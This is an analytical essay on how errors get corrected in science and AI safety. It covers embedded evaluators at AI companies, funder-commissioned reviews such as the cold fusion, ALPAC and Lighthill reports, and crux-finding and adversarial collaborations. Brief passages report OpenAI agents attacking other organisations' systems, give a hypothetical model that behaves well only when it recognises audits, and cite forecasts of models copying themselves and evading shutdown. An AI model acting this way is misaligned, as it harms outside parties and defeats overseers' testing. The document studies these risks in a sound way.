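Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do harm while only the company is using it. Apollo also says that the fault behind the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations' systems, arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. An evaluator who works inside the company can in principle find such a fault before the model is finished.

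On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, under the terms in its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

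OpenAI followed a month later with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects most of their terms. Two of the evaluators published their own accounts: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication | Main restriction |
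|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, acceleration study | Internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | METR controlled methods and conclusions | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | Employee-like, for six staff | METR publishes its results | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and researchers | Two public reports | Apollo can't use what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
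| METR at OpenAI | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings after redaction | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests | One public report | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings | Some findings | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

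In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots because they know what an outsider has failed to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

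Anthropic and OpenAI ended up with less control over at least some evaluators than they had wanted. Two people interviewed by Reuters said both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish until at least 5 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic answered that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports.

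Formal rights are a poor guide to how much the public learns. In October Anthropic could have vetoed a METR review of another part of the August report, but it removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). That was a light review based only on the company's internal report. For the acceleration study METR saw far more sensitive material, and Anthropic redacted far more. Deeper access makes evaluators more likely to find an error, but it also gives the company more reason to withhold the evidence.

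The most useful protection may be the evaluators' right to disclose what the company withheld. METR could state which of its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and Apollo can reveal when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said. Readers still can't check the evidence, but they can tell which claims they have to take on trust.

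### Independence, and what happens to a finding

Outside evaluators who think like developers will miss the same errors that developers do. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in the company, but a shared office can matter as much as share ownership to whether two groups make the same assumptions.

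METR's record is better than we would expect from this criticism. It called the February evidence inadequate and disputed the wording of the August report, and Anthropic can't have welcomed either finding. But both times METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when METR thinks a profitable model is too dangerous to use. Goodfire's independence is more open to question. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work.

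A more basic difficulty is that auditors need something definite to audit. An accountant compares a company's books with settled rules, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies seldom make claims about risk precise enough to verify or refute. She worries that talk of auditing is premature. If she is right, opaque expert judgement is a bad substitute for settled rules, because other researchers need to see the evidence to work out what the rules should be. Apollo's plan at OpenAI partly addresses the lack of precise claims. Apollo will test four stated claims, including that models have not attempted to subvert oversight during internal use.

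Even if auditors reduce the detection lag to zero, the company can still train or release the model as planned. Gyges notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank supervisor's authority is backed by law. Apollo Research concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on decisions. So far incidents have had more visible effects than audits. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training after models misbehaved in a series of cases.

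Transluce's agreement does let it reach people outside OpenAI's management. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive all of Transluce's findings, unredacted, and Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The public report will omit everything about internal-only models, so for those models the committee will be the only outside check on what OpenAI does with the results.

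## What can funders do by requiring reviews?

An outside evaluator can tell an AI company that its evidence is weak, but the company decides what to do about it. A funder has more power over the people it supports, because it can stop paying them. A funder-imposed review is an assessment that a funder requires or commissions and that can change what the funder pays for. Such a review can shorten all three parts of an error-correction lag.

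In the invented case of the faulty water-pipe coating, the detection, acceptance and spread lags were 12, 7 and 15 years. Suppose a national agency had been subsidising the coating since 1990. It could have paid an engineer to dig up a stretch of pipe in 1995, given a panel one year to decide what the pits meant, and ended the subsidy two years later. The lags would have been about 5, 1 and 2 years, and cities would have stopped buying the coating by 1998, before the council signed its contract in 2005.

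This assumes that the pits were visible by 1995. If the bacteria needed ten years to do noticeable damage, the engineer would have found no pits, and the agency might have renewed the subsidy with more confidence. Withdrawing money also changes practice more than the literature, since researchers don't need funding to keep citing a discredited finding.

### Seven months to judge cold fusion

In March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, and measured more heat than they thought any chemical process could explain. On 24 April the US energy secretary, James Watkins, asked his department's advisory board to review what the experiments and theory showed, what research could explain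 them, and what the department should pay for. He set deadlines of 31 July for an interim report on the first question and 15 November for a final report on all three.

The Energy Research Advisory Board's panel of 23 visited six laboratories and explained its reasoning in *Cold Fusion Research* (1989). One problem was the missing fusion products. Known fusion reactions that produce one watt of heat also produce about a trillion atoms of tritium or helium every second. Nobody had found anything close to that many, and Pons and Fleischmann's own neutron count was a billion times too low for the heat they claimed.

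The reported excess heat was also doubtful. The current splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, which carry energy away as they escape. Experimenters therefore subtracted that energy from the electrical input and compared the remainder with the heat produced. But if the gases recombined inside the cell, their energy stayed there as heat, and the subtraction made ordinary heat look like a surplus. In the original paper, only two of nine cells had a surplus too large for recombination to explain, and both exceeded that limit only slightly.

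A group at Texas A&M University had announced on 11 April that it had confirmed the excess heat, but it retracted the result on 19 June, while panel members were visiting. In mid-July, the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research* reported the panel's draft verdict. That was less than 90 days after Watkins's letter, so the draft verdict would have come within the longest initial wait that Amodei proposes for new AI models.

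The full board approved the final report on 8 November. The panel advised against any special programme for cold fusion but was sympathetic to modest support for carefully designed experiments. The Department of Energy (1990) accepted this advice the following March. A second review, in 2004, reached much the same conclusions. No reviewer wanted a federal programme, though nearly all thought agencies should consider individual proposals (Greco, 2021, *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*).

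The panel deserves little credit for detecting the error. The equipment was so simple that scientists began repeating the experiment within hours of the announcement, and the panel estimated that this work cost tens of millions of dollars in the United States. When the panel first met, at a workshop in late May, seven laboratories were already presenting negative results. The panel mainly helped the department reach a decision. Supporters could blame any failed experiment on some unknown factor, so the panel admitted that it could not disprove every claim, but Watkins only needed to know whether the evidence justified spending money.

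### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had been funding research on automatic translation for about a decade. Their joint group set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise on it, and the committee published its report 31 months later, in November 1966. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, re-examined what the committee had argued.

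The committee decided at the start that only practical benefits could justify the research, and so did not consider funding it as science. It then found little practical need. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The Air Force had a working system for translating Russian, but people had to correct its output, and a document took 109 days to come back, while outside contractors took at least 65. The committee concluded that there was no useful machine translation and no predictable prospect of any.

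Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and did not seem to justify the money. But he considers one of the committee's main comparisons unfair, because it set samples from four general-purpose systems, two of them still experimental, beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration that its designers had built to handle only those sentences. The committee also considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian, and ignored what businesses might want translated from other languages.

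Substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years. Hutchins warns against blaming ALPAC for all of this, since several projects had ended before the report and two continued into the 1970s. The committee had recommended research on tools for translators, and its chairman urged the National Science Foundation to support computational linguistics. But the public and other scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless, and for years researchers kept quiet about their interest in it. Hutchins recounts in *Machine Translation* that work continued in Europe and Japan, and that the field revived in the 1980s with new approaches.

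### Lighthill's report on AI

Britain's Science Research Council got a review of AI much faster. Its head, Brian Flowers, wrote to the mathematician James Lighthill in September 1971, and Lighthill submitted his report in 1972. He spent 39 working days on it and charged £491.40, according to *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020).

Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* presents a lay person's view of the field after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He divided the field into three parts. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) says he saw real gains from factory automation and from the use of computers in psychology and neurology. He was far more dismissive of the work in between, on artificial intelligence for its own sake. Even in automation he found disappointments, such as programs for proving theorems, where the number of combinations to search grew so quickly that faster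 computers hardly helped.

Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill was unqualified and hasty, and had consulted too few AI experts, especially outside Britain. But Lighthill listed about fifty contacts, including the American AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* criticizes Lighthill for naming many authors but no specific papers. To its credit, the council published the report in 1973 together with comments from four other researchers, including Michie.

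More seriously, the review was less independent than it looked. Agar found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, and traces Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. A council may learn very little from a review if it picks a reviewer with a known view and hints at the answer it expects.

Many accounts treat the report as a major cause of the "AI winter", the sharp slowdown in AI research that followed. In 1982 two Cambridge academics, Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, reviewed British AI research and recommended significantly upgrading staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Needham had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973. Lighthill replied that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish by prompting the university to reorganise its AI research.

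| Review | Time taken | Main question | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold fusion panel | April to November 1989 | Is the evidence convincing enough to fund? | No special programme, but modest support for good experiments |
| ALPAC | April 1964 to November 1966 | Does the US government need machine translation? | Fund tools for translators and basic work on language instead |
| Lighthill | September 1971 to 1972 | How does AI look to an outsider? | Favour work tied to practical automation or the study of the brain |

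### Did the verdicts stop good work?

The quality of machine translation and the size of the AI field today don't prove that ALPAC and Lighthill were wrong. Today's systems learn from vast amounts of data and run on computers that nobody had in 1973. More money for the older methods might have brought success sooner, or it might have paid for another twenty years of disappointing results.

The clearer mistake was letting a judgement about existing methods decide the future of a whole subject. ALPAC could show that current translations were bad by printing some, but it had no comparable evidence about untried methods. The cold fusion panel had a narrower question and allowed more for the possibility that it was wrong, since a researcher with a good experiment could still apply for an ordinary grant.

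Alignment funders could ask either kind of question. A panel might find out in months whether a particular test detects deception in a particular model, as long as somebody can plant a deception and see whether the test finds it. The question of whether interpretability will ever make AI safe is closer to what ALPAC was judging, and one panel's answer is a poor reason to end all support. Reviews also need to be quick, because one that began now and took as long as ALPAC's would finish in mid-2029, more than a year after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

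If AI timelines are short, the harm from ending a line of work by mistake also depends on how long the work would have taken. With a deadline five years away, abandoning an approach that would have needed three years could be disastrous, while little would be lost by abandoning one that would have needed twenty. Reviewers may not be able to tell the two apart.

### Paying people to repeat studies

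Commissioned panels mostly weigh existing evidence, but a funder can also pay for new evidence. The Dutch Research Council began doing so in 2016, with a fund of three million euros for replication studies. DARPA, the US defence research agency, began a larger programme called SCORE in 2019, which eventually involved 865 researchers. According to the New York Times (2026), the programme originated with a DARPA official who wondered whether AI could predict which studies to trust. To find out, researchers first needed many more replications to compare with the predictions.

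Tyner and colleagues published the replication results in April, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). They tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 55% of the claims held up, or 49% of the papers when each paper counts once. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the typical effect explained about 1% of the variation in an outcome instead of about 6%. Not every failed replication means the original claim was wrong, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen ways of scoring it.

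These results appeared roughly 7 to 17 years after the original papers, so the funding came too late to make detection quick. A funder could get more from the same money by starting replications sooner and choosing which claims to test. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two groups of human forecasters predicted the outcomes of replications with 76% and 78% accuracy. Suppose half of 100 claims would fail to replicate, and forecasters judge 76% of each half correctly. They would flag 50 claims as likely to fail, of which 38 would fail. A funder that can afford 20 replications would then find about 15 failures by testing flagged claims, compared with about 10 by choosing at random. Three automated methods were not consistently effective, but they came from a programme that began in 2019, so this is weak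 evidence about what current AI models could do.

Requiring grantees to share their data and code costs much less than replication. In another part of SCORE, researchers looked for the data behind 600 papers and could get it for only 24%. When authors had shared both data and code, reanalysis at least approximately reproduced the published result 91% of the time, compared with 38% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Careful authors may be more willing to share, so requiring everyone to share might not raise the success rate to 91%. It would still let outsiders find mistakes that they can't look for now.

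### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Alignment also has an example of a commissioned review. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years to MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI was then working mainly on "agent foundations", a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should behave. One problem was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove.

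MIRI nominated five recent results. Four technical advisers, including Christiano, Olah and Amodei, reviewed the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and one of its programme officers spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might do in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the approach behind today's models.

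Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If MIRI was right, lukewarm reviews were weak evidence against its work, because better work would have received them too. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but saw no compelling alternative way to judge progress. It also published anonymised reviews of three of the papers. Soares (2016) replied for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* and called the reviews a very valuable record. Other researchers could therefore compare the two sides.

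Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, a sixth of what it had considered giving. It explained that its own assessment might be wrong, that few people were qualified to judge the work, and that the field needed some researchers looking for ways standard approaches could fail.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more, awarding it $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of one of the five results. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical given its advisers' opinions on balance, but it now had a stronger case that the research might be extremely valuable. By 2020 its four grants to MIRI for general support totalled about $14.6 million.

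In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with its Agent Foundations team. AI had progressed so fast that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in the time available. The advisers had given a similar warning eight years earlier. The split doesn't prove that the theory was mistaken, and the team planned to continue independently. The later grants weren't necessarily wasted either, since MIRI could spend them on other work. But the review did not settle the question for the funder that commissioned it. The funder let one enthusiastic expert outweigh the doubts of several others.

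### What alignment funders require now

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund whose backers include governments, charities and AI companies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications for its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Under the first-round rules in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, researchers are paid monthly in arrears, and only if they submit reports on agreed milestones. The rules also require a final report, which the Alignment Project team reviews to see whether the researchers delivered what they promised.

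Monthly payments give the fund many chances to stop a failing project, but milestones mostly check whether the team delivers, so a team could meet all of them and still reach a false conclusion. The fund could catch such errors by making some milestones depend on other people's work, for example by withholding the last payment until a second team has reproduced the main result.

The selection criteria may even discourage checking. Applicants must show originality and go beyond incremental improvements to existing work. A proposal to repeat an influential alignment experiment would probably score badly on these criteria, even if the original experiment supported an important decision.

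DARPA commonly runs its programmes in phases and decides after each one which teams to keep funding. ARIA, a British research agency partly modelled on DARPA, planned a similar approach for part of its Safeguarded AI programme, which aimed to build AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. Up to five teams would spend three and a half months preparing proposals, and ARIA would then give one non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning, subject to strong standards of governance and security. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now marks this part as cancelled.

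ARIA stopped the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications for the second phase closed. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI progress would soon provide many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to buy. When he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams, the chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA put its effort into tools for mathematical verification instead.

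The error here was a forecast, and correcting it took very little time because few people had to accept the correction. However, no outside panel examined the new forecast. If AI companies don't produce those abilities, ARIA will have dropped a part of the programme that it needed. An outside review might have tested this assumption in only a few weeks, although the teams would have had to keep working on their applications in the meantime.

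### When a few funders share an opinion

Reviews, and any mistakes in them, have more influence in a small field with few funders. In 2017 Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid providing more than half of MIRI's funding, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). By 2020 its grants came to roughly 60% of the budgets that MIRI (2020) predicted for 2020 and 2021. The same grant-maker is still a large funder of AI safety. Researchers who depend on one funder have a reason to avoid questions its advisers consider unpromising, so fewer people will be in a position to notice if the advisers share a mistaken assumption.

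ALPAC is an example of the danger. Three agencies had set up a joint group to coordinate their spending, and one committee's advice then affected all of them. Other funders limited the damage. Translation research continued in Europe and Japan, and the German company Siemens paid to revive a project at the University of Texas in 1978.

A valuable proposal is more likely to be funded if several panels judge it independently. If each panel rejects such a proposal 30% of the time, the chance that three independent panels all reject it is only 2.7%. If they all consult the same advisers, the chance could stay close to 30%. But extra panels also let through more bad proposals. If each panel funds a worthless proposal 30% of the time, at least one of three independent panels will fund it about 66% of the time. Alignment funders may be able to tolerate that waste, because paying for a mistaken idea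 doesn't oblige any developer to rely on it.

The Alignment Project allows some of this independence, because each funder in the coalition may score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI provides £5.6 million of the £27 million available, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also members. An AI company might be reluctant to fund research that could make its products look unsafe, but under these rules a government or charity could still support it.

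A funder can also protect minority opinions within a single budget. It might reserve a tenth of its money for proposals that most reviewers reject but one strongly supports. Open Philanthropy did something similar for MIRI in 2016, although it decided case by case. A fixed share would be harder to cut when the majority is confident, which is when a shared mistake is hardest to correct. Most of the money would probably go to ideas that fail, since the majority will often be right.

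Neither arrangement helps if no reviewer or applicant doubts the assumption in question. Three of the four advisers who assessed MIRI for Open Philanthropy later became leading figures in alignment, and funders in a field this small will often have to choose reviewers from the people whose ideas are under review. The Alignment Project has at least widened the pool of researchers. Its first 60 grants include work by economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists, some of whom may question what alignment researchers take for granted.

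## Do public cruxes and adversarial collaborations settle disputes faster?

A funder's panel can end a research programme without persuading the people who believed in it. Another approach is to ask both sides of a dispute, before any results arrive, what evidence would change their minds. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind, and an adversarial collaboration is a study that opponents design together, agreeing on the test in advance. Both methods show fairly quickly what a dispute depends on, but they have been much slower to change minds.

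### How two people find a crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches a method called double crux, in which two people look for a question that is a crux for both of them. Suppose Maya and Tom work at an AI company and disagree about whether to release a new model. Automated audits of the model have found no misbehaviour.

1. They state the dispute as a decision, which is whether to release the model in March.
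2. Each gives a main reason. Maya trusts the audits. Tom suspects that the model behaves well only because it recognises them.
3. Each asks, "If I were wrong about this, would I change sides?" Maya would oppose the release if the model misbehaved when it didn't recognise a test. Tom would support it if the model behaved just as well.
4. They turn the shared question into an experiment. Researchers will adjust the model's internal activations to suppress its recognition of tests, then rerun 1,000 audit scenarios. More than five cases of serious misbehaviour means delay, and five or fewer means release.

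Maya and Tom might otherwise have spent weeks arguing about whether the auditing software is clever enough, though neither would have changed sides over it. Their experiment could still mislead them, because the adjustment might leave some of the model's recognition intact. If Tom would raise that objection after a good result, the experiment isn't yet a crux for him, and he should raise the objection now.

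Writing the agreement down matters because people misremember what they predicted. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many experts recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had. If Maya and Tom publish their agreement, colleagues can hold them to it.

Probabilities make the commitment more exact. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen must then be

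(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 ≈ 15.7%,

because her two possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 20%. Once Alice publishes these numbers, anyone can ask in 2030 why she hasn't moved to 28% or 15.7%. She may have a good answer, since other things will have happened by then, but she has to give one.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters. The participants had incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

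The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a narrower subject (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls, and they and the organisers came up with roughly 250 possible cruxes.

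The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the growing response to AI risk from governments and the public, and a fourth had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that didn't meet the definition.

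Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. So the organisers asked how much the answers to particular questions would help. They measured a person's uncertainty about an event with probability *p* as

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

which is zero when the person is certain and highest at 50%. The value of a crux is the amount by which its answer should reduce this uncertainty on average. Alice's question would remove only about 2% of hers, although it would move her estimate by several percentage points either way.

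The best question on the list would remove about 5% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty and 10% of the median sceptic's. These questions are more useful than the percentages make them seem. For example, if a concerned participant's estimate is 25%, a question with a 20% chance of lowering it to 6% and an 80% chance of raising it to 30% would remove about 5% of their uncertainty.

Questions that matter to one person don't necessarily reduce disagreement between two people. One of the best questions for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

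The table gives each group's median estimates for four of the questions. The risk columns show the chance of catastrophe if the answer is yes, and then if it is no.

| Will this happen by 2030? | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
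| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Each group would respond most to a change of mind among people like themselves. If alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median sceptic's level of worry wouldn't change because it was already almost zero.

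A low estimate also limits how much a forecaster can expect any crux to change it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%. And events before 2030 may be weak evidence about the following seventy years.

The study was more successful at finding where the two groups disagreed. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and were waiting for demonstrations, so a safety researcher would be more likely to persuade them with an experiment than with an essay.

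People may not respond to some of the published cruxes as they said they would, because they predict their own reactions badly. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on a question about two escalating AI disasters, their median answer was that such disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour on a version of the question, their median was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. They also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but the three who cited the public response had just lowered theirs for a similar reason.

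### What the first answers have changed

Most of the questions run until 2030, but the mathematics question appears to have an answer. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The hypothesis is on both the Hilbert and Millennium lists. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, credits Claude with a crucial suggestion, and says that two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed the proof the next day. Under the question's wording,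 a panel makes the final ruling and has to decide whether the key pieces came from prompting an AI.

Both groups had thought this unlikely, so the result should have surprised them. But both had also said that it would barely change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, so their earlier answers don't commit them to a large change of mind. Success in mathematics did lead Patel to expect AI to match human researchers sooner, but someone can expect powerful AI sooner without thinking it more likely to kill everyone.

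The 2022 tournament provides a larger set of answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the progress that AI actually made on four benchmarks, and domain experts gave it 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%.

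Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about green technology. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so we can't yet use short-term accuracy to decide whose view of catastrophe by 2100 to trust.

Events do seem to be changing both groups' forecasts on less extreme questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in a survey that ended in May 2026, experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have more impact than they had nine months earlier.

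### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium's adversarial collaboration was a much more expensive attempt to settle a dispute, this one between two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters look for consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a major part.

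Supporters of both theories met in 2018 and worked with neutral researchers on experiments for which the theories made different predictions. They registered the predictions, and how they would interpret each result, before collecting the data. In the main experiment, 256 people looked at pictures for between half a second and a second and a half while researchers recorded their brain activity by three methods. Two of the predictions concerned timing:

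- If integrated information theory was right, areas at the back of the brain should stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible.
- If global workspace theory was right, the front of the brain should respond briefly when the picture appeared and again when it vanished.

The consortium announced its first results in June 2023 and published the full paper, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, in *Nature* in April 2025. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, as integrated information theory predicted, but the sustained synchronisation it also predicted was missing. The prefrontal cortex carried some information about what people saw, as workspace theory predicted, but not all of it, and it generally did not respond again when the picture vanished.

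Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory could argue that the electrodes covered too little of the brain to detect the synchronisation, and workspace theorists could argue that people may hardly have noticed the picture vanishing. The wider argument became more heated, and in September 2023 a group of 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly in response to news coverage of the first results.

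The seven years produced two specific failures that proponents of both theories now have to explain, and a failed prediction is harder to dismiss when your own side registered it. But few single predictions are essential to a theory. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a different adversarial collaboration on consciousness, warns that searching for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises. The test may concern something peripheral, and some theories may need extra assumptions to make any prediction.

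A simple bet worked better. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years researchers would find a clear pattern of brain activity underlying consciousness. Koch conceded in June 2023, at the meeting where the consortium announced its results. The bet had a deadline and a clear loser, but it settled only whether researchers had found such a pattern by then, and Koch went on supporting integrated information theory.

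Other adversarial collaborations have also tended to end without a loser. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. None said the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed enough.

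Almost everyone who replied would take part again, and most thought the work was better than their usual research. One team discovered that its own choice of analysis had partly caused the conflicting results, a kind of mistake that can go unnoticed for years while each side runs its own studies. These responses are probably too favourable, since nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Isch and colleagues suggest that recording beliefs in detail beforehand would make it harder to cling to a refuted theory, but they didn't test this.

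### Betting on replications

A prediction market can produce a judgement much faster because its participants don't have to agree. In a market on replications, researchers trade shares that pay a dollar if a repeated study confirms the original finding and nothing if it doesn't. If the shares trade at 30 cents, the traders collectively give the finding about a 30% chance of being confirmed.

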